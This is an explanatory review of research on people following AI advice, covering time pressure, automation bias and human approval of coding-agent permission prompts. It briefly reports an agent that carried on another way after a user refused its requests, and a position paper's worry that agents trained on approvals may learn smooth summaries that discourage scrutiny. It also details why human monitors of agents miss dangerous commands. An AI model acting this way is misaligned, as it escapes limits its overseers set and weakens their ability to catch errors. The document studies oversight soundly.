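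Hanaki and colleagues had predicted that participants would pay most for the experts, because earlier research suggested that people distrust algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion". They found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human forecaster. In 2009, Önkal and colleagues had found that people relied less on stock forecasts attributed to a statistical method than on identical forecasts attributed to a human expert.

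In 2019, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people, a pattern they called "algorithm appreciation". Experienced professionals, however, relied on algorithms less than lay people did.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional, so people apparently don't expect to like an AI's advice as much as they do. MIT Sloan reports that participants in work by So, Sussman and Yang also consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones, including on financial questions.

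Merkle also found that the AI's lead shrank when people could watch their investments' performance. That fits Dietvorst's result if some people saw the AI's recommendations lose money. Merkle's explanation is that seeing investment performance distracts people from the quality of the advice, much as past earnings distracted the people in Freer and colleagues' experiment who paid to copy a lucky investor.

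### Adding a human adviser

Many banks prefer giving their staff an AI to replacing them with one. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how customers at a large German savings bank respond to this. They built a model that advised on investing in personal loans, then let bankers see its advice and make the final recommendation. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers got, but on average they didn't make it clearly better or worse.

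Customers visiting a branch then made investment decisions before and after receiving advice. They followed the advice more closely when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. A third group got the joint advice under the banker's name only, and followed it about as closely as the group that knew about the AI. So customers don't seem to have preferred the joint advice because it came from two advisers. A further online experiment suggested that they followed it more closely because they trusted the banker emotionally. There was no sign that people thought the joint advice was more accurate.

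The field experiment included only 137 customers, according to HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work. But the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports a similar pattern. People followed an investment suggestion most closely when it came from a human using an AI tool, and their portfolios deviated from it 9% less than those of people advised by a human alone.

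The bank's customers earned more as a result, because the advice was good. If the advice had been bad, the banker's presence would presumably have made them follow it more closely too. A human in the process can therefore make people less careful about an AI's advice without improving the advice.

### What decides which adviser people follow

The experiments disagree partly because they compare different things. Önkal and colleagues changed only the label on a forecast, so their result reflects what people thought of statistical methods in 2009. Greubel and colleagues changed the label and the wording together, and the wording probably explains much of their result. The early algorithms mostly offered a number, whereas a chatbot can answer an objection and tailor its argument to the person's own investment, so it could win over people who would not have chosen it.

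The label still matters, and its effect seems to depend on the task. Hanaki's participants offered a high price for the algorithm before they had seen any of its forecasts, and Holzmeister's clients delegated to an algorithm more often than to a professional. Both tasks seem suited to a computer. Putting money into a risky loan also involves calculation, but people may want reassurance too, and Yang's customers preferred to have a banker involved. It also matters which human the algorithm is compared with, because other participants are easier to outperform than professionals, and a stranger in a text chat is less reassuring than a banker met in person.

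These experiments compared advisers but did not vary how much time people had or what else they had to do. Hanaki and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally, because their first experiment had a 40-second limit on forecasts and their second had none. The weight people put on the algorithm's advice was about 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Time pressure may not explain this difference, because the second experiment also added feedback after every round and made people earn the points they spent, and the weight on the analysts' advice fell much less.

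## Time pressure and mental load in decisions made with AI advice

When researchers give people less time or a heavier mental load, some people follow AI advice more and some follow it less, and in several experiments little changes. These results conflict less than they seem to, because mental load can make a recommendation harder to check, which favours accepting it, but can also make it harder to use at all.

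### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose someone will accept an AI's recommendation unless a check turns up a mistake. Whether to check depends on four quantities:

- p, how likely the person thinks it is that the recommendation is wrong
- q, the chance that a check would find the mistake
- L, the loss that finding it would avoid
- c, the cost of the check in time and effort

Someone who accepts without checking has an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks pays c, and still loses L if the recommendation is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

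p × q × L > c

Suppose a person thinks a recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong. A check would find a mistake 80% of the time, an undetected mistake would cost 100, and the check costs 3. Checking is worth doing because it avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is more than the check costs.

Time pressure can raise the cost of checking, because it leaves less time for everything else. If the cost doubles from 3 to 6, checking is no longer worthwhile. Overload can also make people miss more mistakes. If a tired or distracted person would find only half of them, checking avoids a loss of 2.5, which is less than the original cost of 3.

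| Situation | Chance of finding a mistake | Cost of checking | Expected loss avoided | Checking pays if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 3.75% |
| Time pressure | 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Overload | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Both | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 12% |

So someone who checks less under load may be making a sensible choice. It can still turn out badly, because p is only their belief about how often the AI is wrong. If the true rate is 20%, checking is worthwhile in all four situations, but someone who believes it is 5% will stop checking as soon as the pressure rises.

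The rule leaves out the risk that checking leads someone to reject a correct recommendation. If that happens with 2% of correct recommendations and costs 50 each time, the benefit of checking in the first row falls by 0.95 to 3.05, barely more than the cost of checking.

Reviews of automation bias are broadly consistent with the rule. Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2017 review, summarised by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that people are more likely to trust a system's output when they shouldn't if the output is harder to verify. Harder verification means a higher c, a lower q or both.

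### When advice takes effort to use

Ignoring a recommendation sometimes takes less effort than accepting it, although the rule assumes the opposite. A person who has already reached an answer has to read the advice, compare it with that answer and decide which is better. Someone in a hurry can skip all of this by keeping the original answer, so load should reduce deference in that case.

There is some evidence that time pressure affects how much people rely on AI advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, describe an earlier experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Giving them less time to look at the problem before their first answer had no consistent effect.

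One would therefore expect people under load to choose whichever answer takes the least effort, much as some overloaded investors chose a default fund or a sure payment. That means copying the advice if it is on the screen from the start, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one.

In the main experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, using a list of rules that linked symptoms to treatments. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with each case, and others saw it only after answering, when they could still change their answer. Some also had a 60-second countdown for each case, though they could take longer.

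The researchers counted over-reliance whenever someone's answer matched a wrong or inferior recommendation. The accuracy scores below give half credit for an inferior medicine.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
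| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after own answer | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

The timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the puzzle. The 8-point rise among people who answered before seeing the advice was only marginal. This partly fits the idea that people take the easiest answer, but if they did, over-reliance should have fallen in the group that answered first.

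These people lost little accuracy by relying more on the AI. Their accuracy score fell by 0.03 under the timer, compared with 0.15 for people who had no AI, and they solved each puzzle in little more than half the time. They still did slightly better than the AI did alone (0.70). Judging the timer by the over-reliance figures alone would greatly exaggerate its harm.

Some of the extra over-reliance may also have been coincidence rather than deference. People made more mistakes of their own under the timer, so more of those mistakes probably happened to match the AI's, especially when the AI recommended an acceptable medicine that was easy to settle for.

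The effect also didn't appear in every group or experiment. A third group in the same experiment got a random mixture of advice before, advice after and no advice, and its over-reliance was 50% without the timer and 44% with it. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. Their over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which would have made the two kinds of shift look more alike. If supervisors do the same, they may not go back to checking carefully when a busy period ends.

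### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Lay participants solved the alien puzzles, with nothing at stake for any patient. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they saw the same images, this time with an AI's prediction. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

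The AI was a real image-recognition model. About half of its predictions were very accurate, and the rest were substantially too high or too low.

Laboratories need these estimates to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. One common test requires 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right two weeks earlier gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure didn't make them more frequent.

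The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the prediction was right or the expert would have been wrong without it. The rate must be higher among the remaining cases, where an expert could give up a right answer for a wrong prediction. However, people change some of their estimates over two weeks even without AI, and no group repeated the task without it, so we can't tell how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

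AI advice also corrected 29 wrong answers, fewer than the 38 it spoiled, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Judged by the size of the errors, the experts did better with the AI:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error in the 19 cases where a wrong prediction replaced a right answer | 19.4 | 27.8 |

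Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice, and it rose significantly under the countdown. But this measure ignores the direction in which people change their estimates. Someone who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the AI, yet scores 0.25. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score rises even when people pay no more attention to the AI. The researchers also fitted the final estimates as a mixture of the first estimate and the AI's prediction, which doesn't have this problem. The weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, so the increase in reliance is probably real but modest.

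The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They base this on the errors in the last row of the table, which grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points. This evidence is weak because, with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied this much, a gap of 8 points has a standard error of about 6, even treating every case as independent.

The countdown made the experts' own estimates worse, so they may have been right to rely on the AI more. The AI reduced their average error by about 3 points with the countdown and about 2 points without it, although that difference could be due to chance. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less, but the researchers didn't report whether they were right to do so.

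### Time pressure can correct under-reliance

A little extra deference helps most when the adviser is excellent and people normally ignore it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied such a case in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person, as a passport officer must decide. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's decision, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

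The system's help improved people's accuracy at every speed, and it helped most when they had seen the faces for the shortest time. Yet they still did worse on average than the system alone, which was right 12 times out of 13, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Without the faces on the screen, they could check its answer only against their memory. Their q was therefore low, and lowest after a two-second look, which made a vague impression a weak reason to overrule the system.

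This experiment gives less information about over-reliance. Accuracy fell at every speed when the system was wrong, but the system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the results weren't statistically significant. Hua and colleagues think people were too good at the easier set for the system to help them much.

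Older work on military-style tasks found something similar. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better.

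This result suggests that more time does not always improve oversight. Time to think helps only if the person's own judgment is better than the recommendation. However, a supervisor is usually there to handle the cases where the system fails, and a higher average score can hide worse performance on those cases.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In the experiments so far, participants received advice without asking for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them choose whether to consult a chatbot. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting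 wrong answer to others.

In the first study, people with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's mistakes were the ones people tend to make anyway. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Having access to a chatbot that was wrong therefore lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points.

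The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Opened the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |

*The last two rows include only puzzles for which people opened the chatbot.*

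These results show no sign that time pressure increases deference. People were much worse at the puzzles when they had 30 seconds, so they had good reason to trust a decent adviser more. But they opened the chatbot slightly less often and followed fewer of its right answers. The effort of using advice is a plausible explanation, since 30 seconds is not long to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. Some people may also have run out of time.

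Under time pressure, people followed the chatbot's right answers 13 points less often and its wrong answers 2 points less often. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so we can't conclude that time pressure made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot was still useful when it was right: people who opened it at least twice solved 71% of those puzzles within 30 seconds, more than twice the rate of people working without it. They solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong.

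In their third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it.

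Both changes fit the checking rule. Paying people for correct answers increases L, the loss that a successful check avoids, and feedback increases p by showing them that the chatbot is often wrong. Because everyone in the group got both, the study can't show which mattered more. Even with both, people followed well over half of the wrong answers they saw.

### Programming to a deadline

Most professional work with AI involves more than accepting or rejecting single answers. A programmer may let an AI write one function, ask it to explain another and discard a third. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, devised a measure for this kind of work and tried it on 40 freelance developers, who each built a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four.

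The researchers recorded every keystroke and click and had a language model break the recording down into steps. For each step that used AI, the model estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without it. If n is the number of steps the developer actually took and m is the estimated number without AI, then

offloading score = (m − n) / m

A developer who took 60 steps, for a job that would have taken 100 without AI, gets a score of 0.4.

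The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit, a statistically significant difference. Developers with one hour directly reused the AI's output in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours. The one-hour group also rejected the output less often, 16% of the time compared with 23%.

Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, partly because of the experiments by Swaroop, Rosbach and Hua, and they used the deadlines to test whether their score could detect the increase. If the score had been the same under both deadlines, they would have had to doubt the score, so the same data can't also serve as independent proof that deadlines increase reliance. Several simpler measures, including the share of the final code that came from the AI, showed no significant difference. But one simple count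 did, with AI involved in 16% of the steps under the short deadline and 10% under the long one. This count makes the result more convincing because it doesn't depend on guessing what people would have done without AI.

The study doesn't show that the developers over-relied on AI. Letting an AI write more of the code is an obvious response to having a quarter of the time, and the researchers didn't vary whether the AI's output was right. Afterwards, they quizzed the developers on how their applications worked. Across all 40, those with higher offloading scores understood their code only very slightly less well (a correlation of −0.15). The link was much stronger, at −0.44, once the researchers excluded the 30% of developers who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. They picked out this group after seeing the results, so the stronger figure is hard to trust. Some of the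 excluded developers had used AI to learn how to build things they couldn't have built before.

### Experiments in which load made little difference

Several other experiments found that time pressure did not increase deference, or even reduced it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as an example of people relying less on automation when time was short. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people looked for forbidden objects in X-ray images of bags, sometimes with an automated aid. Their accuracy was 83.7% under high time pressure and 90.4% under low time pressure. High time pressure increased both misses and false alarms, but the increase in misses was larger. Overall, people were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

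The closest test to an advised investor's situation is a bachelor's thesis from Radboud University, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026). Its 71 participants, nearly all students, played a game in which they decided whether to trust another player with money. They saw the other player's last three moves and a piece of advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. In the second half of the experiment, they also had a time limit.

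People followed the advice between 41% and 42% of the time in every condition. Neither the time limit nor the source made a detectable difference, and the time limit didn't change people's preference between the sources. Given the statistical uncertainty, the time limit could have raised or lowered the rate by about five or six percentage points, so the thesis is decent evidence against a large effect in this game.

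Voorter's result is weaker evidence about advice in general. The timed half always came second, so boredom or practice could have cancelled out an effect of time pressure. The sample was also smaller than the 104 people Voorter had planned for. There were only two options, so someone who followed the advice 42% of the time may not have been using it at all, which would leave little deference for time pressure to change. Voorter contrasts the result with an experiment by Yang, Li and others (2025), who found that time pressure did make people follow an AI's advice more.

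Medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had a heavier kind of load. The simple scenarios had three medicines and six pieces of information to consider, and the complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. Some of the simple scenarios also contained an interruption, in which the student had to find three facts, keep them in mind and use them to calculate a dose. None of this changed how the students responded to faulty software:

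| | Simple | Simple, with an interruption | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous error, no alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed the dangerous error, faulty software | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe drug after a false alert | 69% | 59% | 64% |

One reason may be that the extra information doesn't seem to have made the task much harder. Students without any alerts missed about as many errors in the simple scenarios as in the complex ones (first row). The interruption may have made the task harder, but the 9-point increase could be chance. If students missed errors because they didn't know enough about the drugs or didn't look them up, adding five more medicines to the list wouldn't change much. The experiment can't show what happens when people are overloaded.

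### Time pressure and mental load are different

Researchers often treat time pressure and mental load as the same thing. Voorter's thesis, for example, uses a time limit to create "cognitive load". Voorter suggests that this may be why the results differ from those of other studies, many of which had people memorise a sequence of digits or listen to unpleasant noise. Voorter cites Yang and others as also arguing that different kinds of load can have different effects.

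The checking rule gives one reason to expect this. A deadline mainly makes each check take up a larger share of the available time, and people can respond by checking only what matters most. A second task that takes up working memory makes people check less well, and they may not notice. In Padmakumar's study, developers with one hour and those with four rated the demands of the task almost identically, so a deadline needn't feel like a mental load.

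Most of the evidence described here is about deadlines. The interruption in Lyell's experiment came closest to a second task, but it lasted for only one question. There is moderate evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice when they can already see the advice and accepting it is the quickest way to finish. There is much less evidence about people who have enough time but too much to think about, which is probably the more common situation for someone supervising several AI systems at once.

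*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is a larger experiment on mental demands that is still under way. It was registered in August 2026, with about 600 participants in China and the United States. Each will complete eight reasoning tasks, some easy and some hard, with AI recommendations that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The trial should be able to show whether people get worse at telling right advice from wrong when the task is hard. The registered end date is February 2027, and the registry gives no results yet. But every task in the registered design comes with a recommendation, so if people make more mistakes on hard tasks when the AI is wrong, it will be difficult to tell how many they would have made alone.

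## Approving an AI agent's actions over a long session

In most experiments on AI advice, people judge a few dozen recommendations, many of them wrong. Someone who supervises a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, may answer hundreds of approval requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless. Before the agent runs a command that could change or delete something, it can show a permission prompt, where the supervisor approves or refuses that one action. The supervisor then returns to other work until the next prompt appears.

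Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Many permission prompts are hard to judge. Most show only the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a project's set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and the supervisor would have to open the file to see that code.

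Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

### One dangerous command per session

A controlled experiment on how well people do this job appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.)

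Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have let an agent wipe a test machine when they would never let it wipe their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also explaining its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check, so a low figure for humans supported its case.

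The fall from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. Even the early group missed most of them, perhaps because testers had learned to click through prompts long before the study, or because they never thought checking them was part of the job.

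In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, which may be right, but a perfect supervisor would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The figure also excludes prompts that people have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command. Switching prompts off also has risks, since automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

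The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But the gap between 39% and 3% is a poor measure of attention, since people can reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. A programmer might discuss every plan at length and an hour later still approve a command that deletes the wrong folder.

### Fatigue, learned trust or different people

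Security researchers often describe approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. The fall over the session looks like a clear case of it. The automated check did equally well early and late, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose four in five testers are careful and catch 20% of dangerous commands, the rest are quick and catch 5%, and nobody changes during the session. Early on, the group catches 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. Quick testers also get through more prompts. If only they reach 50, the late catch rate is 5%. This reproduces Anthropic's result exactly without any fatigue.

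Learned trust could produce the same pattern. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has evidence that this agent seldom proposes anything dangerous, and it is reasonable to check a reliable agent less. A rest would help a tired supervisor but wouldn't change the mind of one who had concluded that the agent was safe. Anthropic's test can't separate these explanations, and they may all be partly right.

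A browser game gives some evidence about how the same people perform over time, though a session lasts only minutes. Players approve or refuse an agent's commands under a time limit, and about a third of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The developer grouped the plays by how many commands the player handled, which avoids comparing long sessions with short ones. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end. Fatigue could explain the late rise, but the developer notes that players may also have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

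Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed real reviewers for much longer. They studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

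Yu and colleagues think habit is a better explanation than learned trust, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. But by the checking rule, someone with good reason to expect fewer mistakes should also check less. Better code would also attract fewer comments, and all the agents received updates during the period. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't show whether the reviewers were becoming careless or adjusting to better agents. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that the reviewers were getting busier.

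People may miss an agent's errors even when they are not tired and have little experience of working with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and passed the basic checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, 79% of their ratings of confidence that the solution met the requirements were 4 or 5 out of 5.

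Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may therefore be enough to make people relax, although those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also caught more hidden defects in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%), so tiredness can't have been the main influence. By the second half, they had seen the results of their first three solutions.

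### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

An invented example shows why a supervisor might learn to approve almost everything. Suppose an agent asks for permission 10,000 times and 10 of the commands are dangerous. The supervisor catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuses 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1.4 | 298.6 | 300 |
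| Approved | 8.6 | 9,691.4 | 9,700 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The supervisor refuses 300 commands, about one of which is dangerous. Refusing 300 at random would stop 0.3 dangerous commands on average, so the supervisor does better than chance, but nearly nine dangerous commands still go through. Review lowers the rate of dangerous commands from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,120 among those approved.

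A perfect supervisor would approve even more, 99.9%, and refuse exactly the 10 dangerous commands. This supervisor's real problem is refusing the wrong 3%. (Some of those refusals may have nothing to do with safety. People also refuse a command because they would rather the agent did something else.)

Almost everything this supervisor can observe suggests that approving is right. At 100 prompts a day, a dangerous one comes along about once every ten working days, so approving is the right choice 999 times in 1,000. It also lets the agent continue at once, whereas nearly every refusal delays harmless work. When the supervisor does approve something dangerous, the damage may not show for weeks, for instance if the command has copied a password to somebody else's server.

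Careful reading also takes time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 prompts takes about 22 hours, which is more than two hours per dangerous command even if the reviewer catches all ten. Two hours is worth spending to stop a command that would have erased a customer database, but not one that would have deleted a file that takes five minutes to restore.

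Rarity also affects how suspicious a command should look before the supervisor refuses it. Let L be the loss from approving a dangerous command and r the cost of refusing a safe one. After reading the prompt, the supervisor should refuse if

chance that it is dangerous × L > chance that it is safe × r

Suppose L is 100 times r. The browser game has about two safe commands for every threat, so a player should approve only commands that look at least 50 times more typical of safe behaviour than of dangerous behaviour. In the invented example, there are 999 safe commands for each dangerous one, so the supervisor should approve a command unless it looks at least 10 times more typical of dangerous behaviour than of safe behaviour. A person with the same priorities and the same ability to tell safe commands from dangerous ones should therefore approve many commands at work that they would refuse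 in the game.

But a clearly dangerous command should easily meet even the stricter test for refusal, so a sensible reluctance to refuse can't by itself explain why 86% of Anthropic's testers approved one. More likely they didn't read it, didn't understand it, or didn't think it mattered in a test environment, where L is close to zero.

People do much better when bad requests are common:

| Test | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
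|---|---|---|
| Yan, people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

These tests differ in too many ways for frequency alone to explain their different results. The players knew that the goal of the game was to find threats. The 34 people in Yan's group had no software background and supervised an imaginary assistant, whose bad requests included reading their bank transactions and phoning an airport without being asked. 88% approved the airport call, and some of them may have wanted it. Still, the game's two-thirds catch rate is not a good estimate of how people perform at work.

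### Rare targets and sustained attention

Psychologists who study vigilance ask people to watch for an occasional signal over a long period. People detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief. A radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a permission prompt stays until the supervisor responds, so a supervisor who misses a dangerous command didn't miss it because it disappeared too quickly.

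Research on visual screening is therefore a closer match. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things stayed much the same on average, but they wanted much more evidence before they would report a target. Some of this shift is sensible, because the formula for refusing also calls for more evidence when targets are rare. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be too high.

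Professional screeners did not show a reliably smaller shift than novices, so expertise may not protect supervisors against it. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback almost always confirms that there was nothing to find. A supervisor who approves a safe command and watches the work continue gets similar feedback, though nobody seems to have tested whether it has the same effect.

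A different threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The two problems call for different remedies. A supervisor whose threshold is too high has read the command and might be persuaded to take smaller warning signs seriously, but one whose mind is wandering hasn't taken the command in.

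### Supervisors who lose the ability to supervise

So far the worry has been that supervisors stop paying attention. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents also makes supervisors less capable of doing the job.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Once a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice and follows the situation less closely. Yet the operator is there for the unusual cases that the machine can't handle, which demand the most skill. As the machine improves, the operator becomes less prepared for the cases it still can't handle.

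Mitchell and colleagues apply this to coding agents. A programmer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to recognise bad code. The programmer also has to check the agent's work while using it, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

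The paper reviews other people's research and presents no new experiment. It also combines processes that work at very different speeds. Attention can lapse within an hour and recover after a break, whereas a skill takes months to fade and may take months to regain. Anthropic's study provides some evidence about attention but none about the loss of skill. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

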